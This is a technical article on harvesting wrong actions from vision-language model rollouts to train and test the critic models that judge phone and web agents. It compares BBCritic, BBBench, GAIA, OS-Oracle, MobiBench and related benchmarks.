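# Semantic hard negatives from vision-language model rollouts as tests of the models that judge agents

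## Agents, the models that judge their actions, and hard negatives

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop by operating the screen as a person would. It receives a screenshot, taps or types, and repeats this with each new screenshot until the task is done. Most of these agents run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Agents make mistakes, and one mistake tends to lead to others, because a wrong tap changes what the screen shows at the next step. Developers therefore often add a second model, called an evaluator, to judge the agent's actions.

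Evaluators also make mistakes, and measuring how often requires testing them on wrong actions. Absurd actions are of little use for this. To get better ones, researchers have a vision-language model attempt the same step many times and keep the attempts that differ from what a human demonstrator did. They then check whether the evaluator accepts these attempts or prefers them to the right action. In *Beyond Binary*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) call these actions "semantic hard negatives". They train a judging model, BBCritic, on them and include more of them in BBBench, a test for judging models in general. Whether a poor score on such a test reveals a weakness in the evaluator depends on the actions themselves, which the name assumes are both wrong and hard.

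### One step of one task

Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, give an example of a single step. An agent must find someone's post on Twitter and send it to an email address through Google Mail. So far it has opened Twitter, tapped the search icon, tapped the search box and picked "Musk" from the recent searches. The current screenshot shows a feed of posts. Two candidates for the next action are a tap on the first post's share button, which is correct, and a tap on a button described as "Letter", which is wrong. The "Letter" button is probably the envelope icon for Twitter's direct messages, which would make it a tempting choice because the task involves sending something.

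Agents have only a few types of action, which in Wanyan and colleagues' set-up are click, long press, type, scroll, home, back and done. But a click can target any element, so an ordinary page offers dozens of candidate actions, about 31 on average in BBBench.

The policy is the model that proposes the agent's next action. Given the instruction *I*, the history *h* and the current screenshot *o*, it assigns each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *I*, *h*, *o*), and the agent acts by sampling from this probability distribution. A rollout can be a single action sampled at a fixed step or a whole run from the first screen to the last. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds in one training pipeline. The agent first completes whole runs on live websites to collect realistic situations, then samples several new actions for each situation without executing any of them.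 *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "rollout" to mean a forecast of the screens that would follow an action. Harvesting semantic hard negatives relies on single-step rollouts.

A higher sampling temperature *T* makes the rollouts more varied. The sampler raises each action's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, these stay the same at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, so the agent does nearly the same thing every time. At *T* = 2 they become about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. In practice, the model writes an action in fragments of words and applies the temperature to each fragment, so the effect on whole actions is messier. Both He and colleagues and Sun and colleagues sample at a temperature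 of 1.0. At that setting, the 5% action would turn up about three times in the 64 draws that Sun and colleagues take per step.

Researchers commonly label each sampled action right or wrong by comparing it with a reference action, which is the action recorded for the same step in a human or expert demonstration. BBCritic takes its reference actions from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded Android tasks with both overall goals and step-by-step instructions, and GUI Odyssey, a dataset of recorded phone tasks that move between apps. AndroidWorld, which also appears often in this literature, is a live Android environment where an agent succeeds by completing the task rather than by matching a recording.

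The reference action is correct, but the page may offer other correct actions. He and colleagues therefore object to rewards that require an exact match with the demonstration, since these can penalise a valid alternative. Harvesting negatives has the same problem. If a supposedly wrong action would have advanced the task, it is a mislabelled valid action, and an evaluator that accepts it has made no error.

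### What a critic does

A critic is an evaluator that scores a single proposed action, usually before the agent executes it. Researchers who work on web agents call it a process reward model. The critic receives the policy's inputs plus the proposed action: *s* = critic(*I*, *h*, *o*, *a*). The output may be a number or a verdict. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic of the same name that writes out a reason and then a yes or no. A critic that scores an action before it is executed has to predict its effects from a still screenshot. To help their critic a little, He and colleagues mark the spot on the screenshot where the proposed click would land.

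One use for a critic is best-of-*N* selection. The policy samples *N* candidate actions, the critic scores each one, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues mostly use eight candidates. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a critic can score every candidate far too high without doing harm, as long as a correct action scores highest.

Having a judge select among candidates does not always help. Nguyen and colleagues tested selection on 360 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, using a judge that sees three candidates side by side and picks one. With up to 50 steps per task, selection raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B from 44.9% to 47.4%, while the rate for the stronger Qwen3.8-27B went from 65.7% to 65.1%. Success rates varied by a point or two between repeated runs, so the first change is modest and the second is about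 zero. When the policy and judge both had a tutorial for the task, selection raised the stronger model's rate from 68.2% to 71.0%. The limited gains may be partly because the judge and policy are the same model, so whatever leads it to propose a bad action could easily lead it to prefer that action too.

A critic can also veto actions. In an example from Wanyan and colleagues, an agent that has to rename an audio file is about to tap Delete. The critic flags the action before it happens and suggests the Rename button. Using the critic this way raised the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld from 22.4% to 27.6%. A veto needs a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable scores, so their absolute values matter as well as their order. Unlike a critic that only ranks candidates, one with a veto can reject all of them, which, as Sun and colleagues note, leaves the agent with nothing to do.

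The remaining use of the critic is in training, where its verdict becomes the reward. In He and colleagues' pipeline, the critic marks each sampled action as acceptable or not, and the training method then makes the policy more likely to produce actions that did better than their group's average. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, this raised the success rate from 27.5% to 36.6% with a small critic and to 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. Training with rewards based on matching the reference action reached 34.7%. The two critics led to nearly the same success rate even though the small one approved over 70% of actions on average and GPT-5-mini approved about half. He and colleagues argue that training can work with a noisy critic because errors average out over many samples, whereas in best-of-N a single wrong preference decides what the agent does. That seems right for random errors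 but not for systematic ones, because a critic that reliably rewards the same kind of wrong action will train the policy to repeat it.

This differs from judging a finished run, which only requires deciding whether the agent completed the task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) separates outcome reward models, which developers use to filter recorded runs, from process reward models, which give a signal at each step. He et al. use one of each. Their outcome model is GPT-5, which reads complete runs and decides whether they succeeded.

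The verdict on a finished run is a poor guide for labeling its individual actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a successful run may contain redundant or useless steps, and that in a failed run the step that caused the failure is notoriously difficult to find. Expert demonstrations do not help much either, because almost all of their actions are correct, so the wrong actions needed to train or test a critic have to come from another source.

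### Hard negatives before agents

In machine learning, a positive is an example of the thing a model should recognise, and a negative is an example of anything else. For a critic, the positives are right actions and the negatives are wrong ones. A hard negative is a negative that the model has trouble telling from a positive. Jin (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Negative Mining*, gives the usual definition in computer vision, which is a negative that the detector currently rates as positive or ambiguous.

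The idea came from a practical problem in object detection. A classic object detector slides a window across an image and checks each position for the object. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016), background windows can outnumber objects by 100,000 to one, and most of them are trivially easy to classify. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio addressed this problem while building a face detector, without having to decide in advance which backgrounds resemble faces. They trained the detector on faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it, added the background patches it mistook for faces to the training set, and trained it again.

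Later variants also collect examples that the model gets right by too small a margin. Shrivastava and colleagues' method ranks the regions of each image by the model's current error and trains on those with the largest error. In every variant, the set of hard examples changes during training, because a false alarm that the detector has learned to suppress is no longer hard.

Metric learning arrives at the same place by a slightly different road. Here a model learns to place items in a space so that matching items lie close together. A common training rule, the triplet loss, takes an anchor, an item that matches it and an item that does not, and computes

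max(0, *d*(anchor, match) − *d*(anchor, non-match) + *m*),

where *d* is distance and *m* a required gap. If the non-match is already far enough away, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Most randomly chosen non-matches are far enough away, so practitioners go looking for near ones. Retrieval systems that place queries and documents in a shared space have the same need, and BBCritic descends from them. It treats the instruction together with the screenshot as a query and each possible action on the page as something to retrieve, and its score measures how closely the two line up.

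Multiple-choice benchmarks use hard negatives as wrong answers. *SWAG* (2018) has 113,000 questions that describe a situation and ask what happens next. The right ending is the real next caption of a video, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. To make the wrong endings hard, the builders used adversarial filtering. They generated far more wrong endings than they needed, trained classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that the classifiers identified easily, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling. People then removed any generated endings that seemed realistic.

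The best models at the time scored below 60% on SWAG, and people scored about 88%. Then BERT, a new kind of language model, reached over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings, without the situation. Much of its success came from recognising machine-written prose. They built a successor to SWAG, also called HellaSwag, with a better text generator and with BERT itself as the filter. People scored 95.6% on it, and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%. The wrong endings in HellaSwag stay on topic. For example, one advises a driver to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

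A search for supposedly wrong items that a model accepts will also turn up items that are right, which matters for harvested actions as well as for HellaSwag. On the part of HellaSwag drawn from video captions, people at first scored only 60%, because filtering had favoured machine-written endings that were perfectly good. Zellers and colleagues needed several rounds of human checking to raise this to 94%, replacing every ending that workers found realistic.

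### Hard for whom?

HellaSwag's wrong answers were hard for BERT in 2019, but they have not changed since and are mostly not hard for today's models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a current model annotate the validation set and checked a sample against human annotators. They found that 85.1% of the questions contain an utterly implausible wrong answer, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. About 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same when they removed the question or replaced it with filler text.

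In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of filtering model affects a test. They filtered existing test sets with each of 18 models, removing the questions that were easy for that model, and then tested all the models on the remaining questions. Stronger filters made the tests harder for all the models. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% with the strongest filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when the filter came from the same pretrained base. The remaining questions were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed.

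A wrong action is hard for a particular critic when the critic scores it close to or above a right action on the same page. Hardness therefore depends on both the action and the critic. Calling an action hard without naming the critic means, at best, that it is hard for the critics people have tried.

In one example from BBBench, the task is "Open YouTube, search for OpenAI, and subscribe", and the agent has already reached OpenAI's channel. One wrong candidate is the small × that clears the search bar. BBCritic scores the Subscribe button at 8.56 and the × at 7.38. GPT-5, prompted to score the same candidates, gives them 2.90 and 0.35. GAIA, an earlier critic that learned from correct/incorrect labels, gives them −4.66 and −3.98, which ranks clearing the search bar above subscribing. Only the order within each model's scores is meaningful, because the three scales differ. The × is a hard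 negative for GAIA but not for the other two. Sun and colleagues picked this page to illustrate their own critic's strengths, so it can't be used to estimate how often each model goes wrong.

### The black sweater

The actions a critic judges can also be wrong to different degrees. BBBench uses four levels, and human annotators assigned every candidate in the benchmark to one of them. Sun and colleagues illustrate the levels with a shopping page and the instruction "Buy a solid black sweater", using four things the agent might tap, one for each level.

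| Level | On the sweater page | Meaning | Candidates in BBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Buy Now | the most efficient action | 1,612 (8.9%) |
| Suboptimal | Add to Cart | advances the task at extra cost | 652 (3.6%) |
| Semantic distractor | the cart icon | related to the task, no progress | 2,871 (15.8%) |
| Unrelated error | Back | no connection to the task | 13,057 (71.8%) |

If a critic ranks Add to Cart above Buy Now, the agent takes a small detour but still buys the sweater. If it ranks the cart icon above Add to Cart, the agent opens a cart that presumably does not contain the sweater yet, and has to recognise this and find its way back. The second mistake reveals a critic that relies on association, because "buy" and "cart" are related and such a critic will score the icon highly. To score the icon correctly, the critic has to keep track of what has happened so far and what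 the tap would do.

Back is a much weaker test. A critic that preferred it to Buy Now would be seriously flawed, but ranking it last takes hardly any understanding, and crude word matching might be enough. The same is true of a button picked at random. In BBBench, 82% of the 15,928 candidates that do not advance the task are unrelated errors. If a test drew its wrong actions at random from that pool, a critic could accept every semantic distractor and still judge 82% of the wrong actions correctly by rejecting every unrelated error.

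The middle levels are awkward for any critic that has to answer yes or no, because it must either accept or reject Add to Cart. Wanyan and colleagues want their critic to catch slow routes as well as wrong ones. In one of their examples, it directs an agent heading for the Settings app to the quicker Bluetooth switch in the control centre. BBBench instead counts a slow route as progress, and a critic should score it above any action that makes none.

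The four levels also show how loosely the term "semantic hard negative" fits. Sun and colleagues apply it to any sampled action that differs from the reference action, so their definition depends on where the action came from, while the levels describe what it does. Suppose the demonstrator tapped Buy Now. If the policy samples the cart icon, the term fits well. If it samples Back, the action is a negative, but its connection with the task is hard to see. If it samples Add to Cart, the action is valid because it would still lead to buying the sweater, but it is mislabelled as a negative. Strictly, a semantic hard negative is a wrong action that is difficult because of how its meaning relates to the task. How many of the sampled actions meet that standard has to be measured.

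### Other ways to get a wrong action

A random negative is any other element on the page, or any other action, chosen without regard to how plausible it is. Random negatives take almost no effort to produce, and the BBBench counts suggest that they are usually easy to reject.

Rule-made errors take more design. Wu and colleagues start from correct steps and alter them to imitate known agent failings: repeating a click for no reason, typing before selecting the input field, declaring a task finished too early, or clicking the wrong element. *UI-Genie* (2025) alters whole runs by cutting them short, splicing in actions from another task in the same app, or adding steps after the task is complete. The advantage is that the designer controls and knows which error each example contains. The drawback is that a policy might never make that error on that page. A critic may also learn to detect the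 rule instead of the mistake, much as BERT learned to detect machine-written endings in SWAG.

The term "hard negative" is used for more than one of these kinds. Wu and colleagues apply it to their rule-made errors. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) sorts its negatives into easy, moderate and hard, and reserves "hard" for operations that look plausible on the screen but break a rule. *UI-Genie* follows the older usage from object detection and applies the term to samples that a first version of the reward model wrongly accepted. Of these three definitions, only the last requires that a particular evaluator made a mistake. Sun and colleagues' rollout actions do not meet that requirement either, because they come from what a policy tends to do, with no check on whether any critic wrongly accepts them.

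Semantic hard negatives differ from adversarially perturbed inputs, in which an attacker changes what the model sees, for instance by adding faint noise to the screenshot or rewording a label, so that the model's answer flips while the page means the same to a person. A semantic hard negative leaves the page unchanged. The cart icon is a real button in its usual place, and the critic sees the same screen a shopper would. Resistance to one is therefore no evidence of resistance to the other, and a critic that is robust to pixel noise may still send the agent to an empty cart.

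## How wrong actions are harvested from rollouts

Harvesting starts from a recorded step, which consists of the instruction, the history so far, a screenshot and the reference action. For BBCritic, Sun and colleagues treat each recorded step as follows:

1. Give the instruction, history and screenshot to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model with downloadable weights, and sample 64 actions from it at a temperature of 1.0.
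2. Compare each sampled action with the reference action.
3. Discard the actions that match.
4. Keep the others as semantic hard negatives, which leaves about 25 per step.

They do this for 190,072 steps from AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, which yields about 12 million sampled actions and nearly 5 million negatives. They label each action only by comparing it with the reference action, without executing it or labelling it by hand. This assumes that an action that differs from the reference "would not advance the task at this step", so the negatives will include some valid actions.

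Sampling 64 times catches most of a policy's common mistakes and few of its rare ones. An action with probability *p* appears at least once in 64 draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. This is 96% when *p* is 5%, 47% when it is 1%, and 6% when it is 0.1%. In best-of-*N* selection with eight candidates, a mistake with a probability of 5% would appear among the candidates about a third of the time. The harvest therefore includes nearly all the mistakes that a critic will often have to judge, provided that the critic is used with the same policy.

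The yield also depends on how strongly the policy favors one action. If it chooses the reference action 99% of the time, 64 draws contain less than one wrong action on average. If it gives one wrong action nearly all the probability, all 64 draws may be that same action.

Sun and colleagues do not explain how close a sampled click must be to the recorded one to count as a match, although two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. They also do not report whether they remove duplicates. If they keep them, a mistake that appears 20 times could count 20 times as much in training. A rough calculation suggests that they keep most repeats. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 57.9% of steps right on the test portion of AndroidControl and 47.2% on that of GUI Odyssey. If it did about as well on the training portions, 64 draws would contain about 27 wrong actions for AndroidControl and 34 for GUI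 Odyssey, which is not far from the reported 25. Removing duplicates would usually leave far fewer, unless clicks a few pixels apart count as different actions.

### Every other element on the screen

BBCritic first trains on negatives from a simpler source. The program OmniParserV2 lists the buttons, links and input fields in a screenshot, and Sun and colleagues use all of them except the target as negatives. They add scrolling, typing and other non-click actions by rule. This produces about 58 negatives per step, more than twice as many as the rollouts do, and takes one pass of the parser instead of 64 samples from a policy.

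On a shopping page, the parser would list the cart icon, the size chart, the customer reviews and a banner advertising shoes. A competent policy would probably never tap the banner, so that action would not appear in the rollouts. Including it has some value, because a critic may have to judge a worse policy. But most of the listed elements are easy to reject, and "every other element" can include valid actions such as Add to Cart.

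The parser can only vary where a click lands. A policy can also choose the right kind of action with the wrong content, such as searching for "black jacket" when the user wants a sweater. Rules can add typing actions, but these actions tend to be crude. For example, when the task is to subscribe to OpenAI's YouTube channel, one of BBBench's candidate actions is to type an empty string.

Sun and colleagues also tried classic hard-negative mining, in which they trained the critic further on the parser's negatives that it had scored highest. This produced a worse critic than training on rollouts did. They attribute this to the mined negatives coming from the pool the critic had already trained on, while the rollouts contained new mistakes.

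Sun and colleagues note that a weaker policy gives easier negatives and a stronger one gives negatives closer to the reference action. But when a policy is nearly always right, a larger share of its actions that differ from the recording will be valid alternatives, so the negatives collected from it are harder and less reliably wrong.

### What is in BBBench

BBBench mixes the same two sources. Sun and colleagues started from MobiBench, an existing test for phone agents that lists multiple valid actions for screens that have them. They combined the elements that OmniParserV2 found with those in the app's own description of its layout, then added actions from rollouts. BBBench contains 18,192 candidate actions on 591 pages, from 102 tasks in more than 50 Android apps. An average page has about five semantic distractors.

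In BBBench, unlike in the training data, humans label the candidate actions that rollouts supply. A sampled action that would have advanced the task can therefore still be labeled "optimal" or "suboptimal".

The mix of action types gives some idea of where the candidates came from. Clicks make up 72.6%, or about 22 per page. The rest includes roughly four scrolls per page and about one each of typing, opening an app, going back and ending the task. Sun and colleagues write that this mix matches the actions observed in mobile navigation, but a rule that added the same few actions to every page would also explain the numbers. The YouTube page supports this reading, since one of its candidates is to open an app without naming one, which a policy is unlikely to propose.

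The YouTube page also contains near-duplicates. Two of its 36 candidates are optimal, and both tap the Subscribe button, one in the middle and one at the edge. Two of its four semantic distractors tap the search bar, one on the left and one on the right. A critic that misjudges the search bar therefore loses points twice.

Sun and colleagues do not report which model produced BBBench's rollouts, how many actions it sampled per page, whether they removed duplicates, or how many of the 2,871 semantic distractors came from rollouts. The last number matters because either the parser or a policy can add a tempting button to the list. Without that number, a critic's score on BBBench's distractors can't be read as its score on mistakes harvested from rollouts.

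If Qwen2.5-VL-7B also produced the wrong actions in the test, BBCritic had an unfair advantage, because it had trained on millions of that model's mistakes. GAIA, a competing critic, learned from the mistakes of other agents.

### Choosing whose mistakes to collect

In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, propose actions for the training steps of AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey. They labelled proposals that matched the reference action as positives and the rest as negatives, with about equal numbers of each. They argue that the random clicks used as negatives in earlier work do not resemble the errors real agents make.

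GAIA takes both its positives and its negatives from the same agents, an advantage that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. BBCritic's positives are recorded demonstrations and its harvested negatives are a model's output, so any difference in style between them, such as where on a button the click lands, could help a critic tell them apart.

An action counts as correct if it matches the recorded one. A swipe must go in the right direction, typed text and app names must agree after clean-up, and a click must land within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded click. On a phone screen 15 centimetres tall, 14% of the height is about 2 centimetres, which is often enough to reach the next button. This tolerance keeps harmless differences in position out of the negatives, but it also means that a tap on a neighbouring button can count as correct. The critic may therefore learn to approve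 some of the errors that are easiest to overlook.

GAIA then adds a second round. The agents sample eight actions per step, the newly trained critic picks the one it rates most likely to be correct, and Wang and colleagues compare this choice with the reference action. They add the results to the training set and train a new critic on all of it. A wrong choice in this round is a hard negative in the older sense from object detection, because a particular critic rated it above the alternatives. However, if the critic rejects all eight actions, the system takes the first one, so the critic had correctly rejected some of the new negatives. The second round adds about 40,000 negatives to the first round's 137,000. It requires more training and sampling, and its negatives target the weaknesses of one critic, so they may be easy for another.

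For OS-Critic Bench, the test set that accompanies OS-Oracle, Wu and colleagues collect one proposal per screenshot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes an action, and human experts decide whether it would advance the task, even if it differs from the recorded action. The screenshots come from phones, websites and desktops, a wider range of platforms than BBBench or GAIA's training data covers. Collecting one proposal per screenshot shows what the policy typically does and keeps the labelling manageable at 738 actions. But because the set has no second action for the same page, it can test whether a judge rejects wrong actions, not whether it ranks better actions above worse ones.

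Wu and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B for its "balanced accuracy", presumably because a model that is right about half the time produces plenty of both right and wrong actions. A much better policy would make few mistakes, so collecting the same number of wrong actions would take many more samples. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dates from early 2025, and current agents may no longer make many of its mistakes.

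For WebRewardBench, a test for judges of browser agents, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, pair each right action from an expert demonstration with four wrong ones proposed by GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Each element on a web page has an identifier, so they can tell whether two clicks have the same target without a distance threshold. They use rules to remove proposed actions that are likely to be valid too, such as clicking a search box where the expert typed straight into it, and then check the remaining actions themselves.

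Using three policies should broaden the range of mistakes, though perhaps not by much. Kim and colleagues found a similar mix of action types in all three policies' wrong proposals, with clicks the most common. Two of the policies also belong to the same model family.

Having exactly four wrong actions per step makes scoring simple, because a judge that guesses will pick the right action 20% of the time. But a policy does not always make four different mistakes at a step. For their separate training set, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate actions that differ from the right one. An action produced this way may be plausible, but it is not evidence of what the model would do when trying to complete the task.

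### One step or a whole run

All of these methods sample an action at a recorded screen. The screen and the history come from a successful demonstration, so the agent never has to continue from a situation it created.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes situations of both kinds. Its agents call software tools, such as commands for managing files, instead of clicking. In offline sampling, Li, Yao and colleagues give a model the correct history up to some step and ask for the next call. They discard the call if it is equivalent to the reference action and otherwise pair the two. They do not execute the sampled call, and the next step again starts from the correct history.

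In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task and its calls take effect. Li and colleagues keep the runs that fail. A language model with access to a correct solution or a list of milestones then looks for the first wrong step and writes a better action to pair with it. However a pair was produced, three models vote on whether the supposedly right action is better than the wrong one.

One pair shows how a mistake can look reasonable. A user asks the agent to find files with "test" in their names and copy some of them to a backup folder. The agent finds the files and calls the copy command with their full paths. The intention is right, but this version of the command only works on files in the current folder, so the agent should have changed folders first. A rule that swaps in a random tool would be unlikely to produce this error.

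Offline sampling makes the cause of a failure easy to see, because everything before the sampled action is correct. It also takes few resources, since the environment doesn't have to run. However, its histories are tidier than those of a working agent. Online sampling yields the agent's own histories, including detours, but requires running the environment and then finding the error. Of the 987 pairs in the benchmark, 783 come from the two collections of tasks that Li and colleagues sampled online.

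Even the online pairs leave out much of a failed run. Li and colleagues keep only the first wrong step, so if the annotation is right, the history before it contains no errors. They do not make test cases from later steps, where the agent should notice its mistake and recover.

Comparing whole runs keeps those later actions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, present Plan-RewardBench, in which an evaluator sees two complete runs at the same task and must choose the better one. They had several models attempt each task many times with different prompts and temperatures, and these natural attempts make up about 70% of the benchmark's runs. Of the 1,171 pairs, 361 involve recovery from trouble such as a failed tool call or an empty result. A typical bad recovery repeats the failing call unchanged. However, two whole runs can differ in dozens of places, so a wrong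 choice does not reveal which action the evaluator misjudged.

Natural attempts also cover some kinds of failure much better than others. Only 51 pairs test whether the agent properly refused a harmful request, because convincing failures of this kind are rare. Wang and colleagues chose not to add artificial examples, which tend to be weak or have telltale signs.

### Errors made to order

The rest of the runs in Plan-RewardBench contain deliberate errors. Rules produced 8% of them, for example by dropping a budget limit, swapping one name for a similar one or inserting a pointless retry. Another 22% are good runs in which a language model made small edits to what the agent told the user to introduce one particular flaw, such as relying on a condition that the user had since changed. The model did not change the tool calls or their results.

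Such edits keep the two runs nearly the same in style and length, so the evaluator has to find the flaw itself. But an edit that preserves every tool call can't turn a good call into a bad one, which rules out many of the errors that matter most in practice. Length is also not matched in every category of the benchmark. In most categories the better and worse runs have almost the same average length, but in the refusal category the worse runs average about 2,200 tokens (fragments of text) and the better ones about 1,200, so an evaluator could do well there just by preferring the shorter run.

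Wu and colleagues use only rules to produce the wrong actions for training OS-Oracle. The simpler rules make small changes to a recording, such as repeating a click, scrolling again at the end of a page or adding actions after the task is complete. To imitate failed recovery, they find another recording with a similar-looking screen, splice in its next step as an unexpected result, and treat every action except going back as wrong. To produce clicks on the wrong element, they divide the screen into quarters and pick at most one wrong element from each.

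The failed-recovery rule improves coverage by creating steps at which the agent is already lost, which harvesting from successful demonstrations can't do. But it relies on the strong assumption that going back is the only correct recovery, when closing a dialog box or returning to the home screen might work as well. The wrong-element rule spreads its errors over the screen, but it selects elements without regard to meaning, so it will select the shoe banner as readily as the cart icon.

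Each rule produces a known error, so Wu and colleagues can have GPT-4o write an explanation of it for the critic to learn from. Harvested actions come without such explanations, but harvesting does not require listing in advance the ways agents fail, and it can include failures that nobody thought of. Li and colleagues also inserted errors into correct runs to get more training data. This helped clearly on one collection of tasks and hardly at all on another, which suggests that invented errors need to suit the setting.

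Another option is to leave the agent's behaviour alone and change the instruction. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an evaluator that takes a run as a sequence of screenshots and predicts whether it fulfilled the user's instruction. Most of their recordings of people and agents showed successes, so they needed failures. They give GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and ask for an instruction that is plausible in the same program but that the run does not fulfil. If someone had made a column of figures bold, the new instruction might be to make it italic. GPT-5.2 also explains the mismatch and marks the step where it becomes visible. Song and colleagues then check the results by hand.

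This approach takes few resources and leaves no traces of editing in the screenshots, because every screen is genuine. However, it covers only failures in which the agent competently completes the wrong task. Failures in which the agent misses a button, gets stuck or gives up halfway look quite different. The evaluator may also learn to recognise GPT-5.2's style of instruction instead of the mismatch.

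### What labelling costs

Producing wrong actions is cheap compared with establishing that they are wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues give a formula for the number of times their method has to call a judging model:

calls ≈ *S* × *N* × *J* + *S* × *P* × *J*ₚ

Here *S* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of runs per task, *J* the number of judges that score each run, *P* the number of pairs formed per task and *J*ₚ the number of judges that check each pair at the end. With 1,000 tasks, ten runs per task, three judges per run, two pairs per task and one final judge per pair, the total is 32,000 calls, of which 30,000 score individual runs. These calls also take a lot of compute, because the judge has to read everything the agent did.

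The data sets differ greatly in how they decide what is wrong:

| Data set | Purpose | Size | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBCritic's harvest | training | about 4.8 million negatives | differs from the reference action |
| GAIA, both rounds | training | about 177,000 negatives | differs from the reference action |
| OS-Oracle | training | about 150,000 negatives | the rule that made the error, with GPT-4o as a filter |
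| BBBench | test | 18,192 candidates | three human annotators per candidate |
| Plan-RewardBench | test | 1,171 pairs of runs | several models, with people checking 291 pairs |
| ToolPRMBench | training and test | 987 pairs of actions | vote of three models, with people checking some disputed pairs |
| WebRewardBench | test | 776 steps, four wrong actions each | differs from the reference action, then rules and human checks |
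| OS-Critic Bench | test | 738 actions, right and wrong | human experts |

The three largest sets use no human labelling. This is more defensible for training, where a critic may tolerate some wrong labels, than for testing, where a wrong label makes a correct judgement count as an error. BBBench is unusually large for a set with human labels. With three annotators per candidate, it required more than 54,000 judgements, most of them on unrelated errors. Harvesting without the parser's long list would have required fewer judgements, but it would have missed any wrong action the chosen policy never tried.

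Running the actions can replace some of this work. Besides the rewritten instructions, Song and colleagues use about 23,000 runs by 30 agents on 361 OSWorld tasks. After each run, a script inspects the computer to check whether the agent succeeded. About 32% of the runs succeeded, which leaves thousands of genuine failures that nobody had to identify by reading the runs. But someone has to write a script for each task, and the script only shows whether the run as a whole succeeded.

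## When a harvested action is really wrong

A harvested action can be wrong in that it differs from the reference action, makes no progress, or causes the task to fail. If the demonstrator on BBBench's sweater page tapped Buy Now, tapping Add to Cart differs from the reference action but makes progress. Tapping the cart icon makes no progress, although the agent can still go on to buy the sweater. Paying for a white sweater would make the task fail, unless the shop allows cancellations.

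Each meaning calls for different evidence. To establish a mismatch, a program only has to compare two actions. To establish a lack of progress, someone has to compare the situation before the action with the situation after it. Failure is the most demanding, because it depends on what the agent does next. If *s* is the situation, *a* the action and π the policy that takes over afterwards, the relevant quantity is

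*Q*(*s*, *a*) = P(success | take *a* in *s*, then follow π).

Whether an action "leads to failure" depends partly on the agent. If the policy is careful and has unlimited steps, only irreversible mistakes make *Q* low, but almost any mistake does if the policy never notices its errors.

Sun and colleagues describe their harvest differently in two versions of their paper. In the main text of the first version, they harvest "trajectories that are generated with high confidence but result in failure", which suggests whole runs observed to the end. In the current version, they harvest single actions that differ from the reference action. The appendix of both versions gives this mismatch rule and equates a mismatch with a lack of progress, so the revision probably corrected the description without changing the method. The data would hardly have allowed another method, because AndroidControl and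 GUI Odyssey consist of stored screenshots, and when an action departs from the recording, there is no next screenshot to show its effect.

The method therefore depends on mismatch being a good proxy for lack of progress, which requires most steps to have only one right action.

### How many right actions a step has

*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counted the valid actions at each step of 508 phone tasks, drawn from four existing collections that recorded only one action per step. Two language models proposed actions that might advance the task, and 27 non-expert annotators removed the bad proposals and added valid actions that the models had missed. Three annotators then checked each step and settled the list by majority vote. The 4,173 screenshots had 12,339 valid actions in total, an average of 2.95 per step. Screens with more elements tended to have more valid actions.

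Some of these alternatives are trivial. For example, the models are instructed to consider clicking a search box as well as typing into it. Others are different routes to the same goal, such as booking a flight by tapping the search button, typing a destination into the search bar or opening a page of suggested trips.

Ignoring valid alternative actions can lower scores substantially. Im and colleagues ran the agent m3a, powered by GPT-4.1, on tasks from AndroidWorld. Human judges who read its complete runs put its success rate at 32.27%. The rate was 16.18% when scoring accepted only the recorded action at each step, and 33.97% when it accepted any listed valid action.

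Im and colleagues describe this last result as 94.72% agreement with human judges. The figure appears to come from comparing the two overall rates, since a gap of 1.70 points is about 5.3% of 32.27, so it does not show that the two methods agree on individual tasks. On the most crowded screens, MobiBench gave the agent 47.91% and the judges gave it 17.36%. Im and colleagues say this is because their test returns the agent to the recorded route after every step, and annotators tend to record short routes. In live use, an agent that chose a valid but longer route would have to complete it. An action can therefore make progress and still lead to failure if the agent cannot handle the steps that follow.

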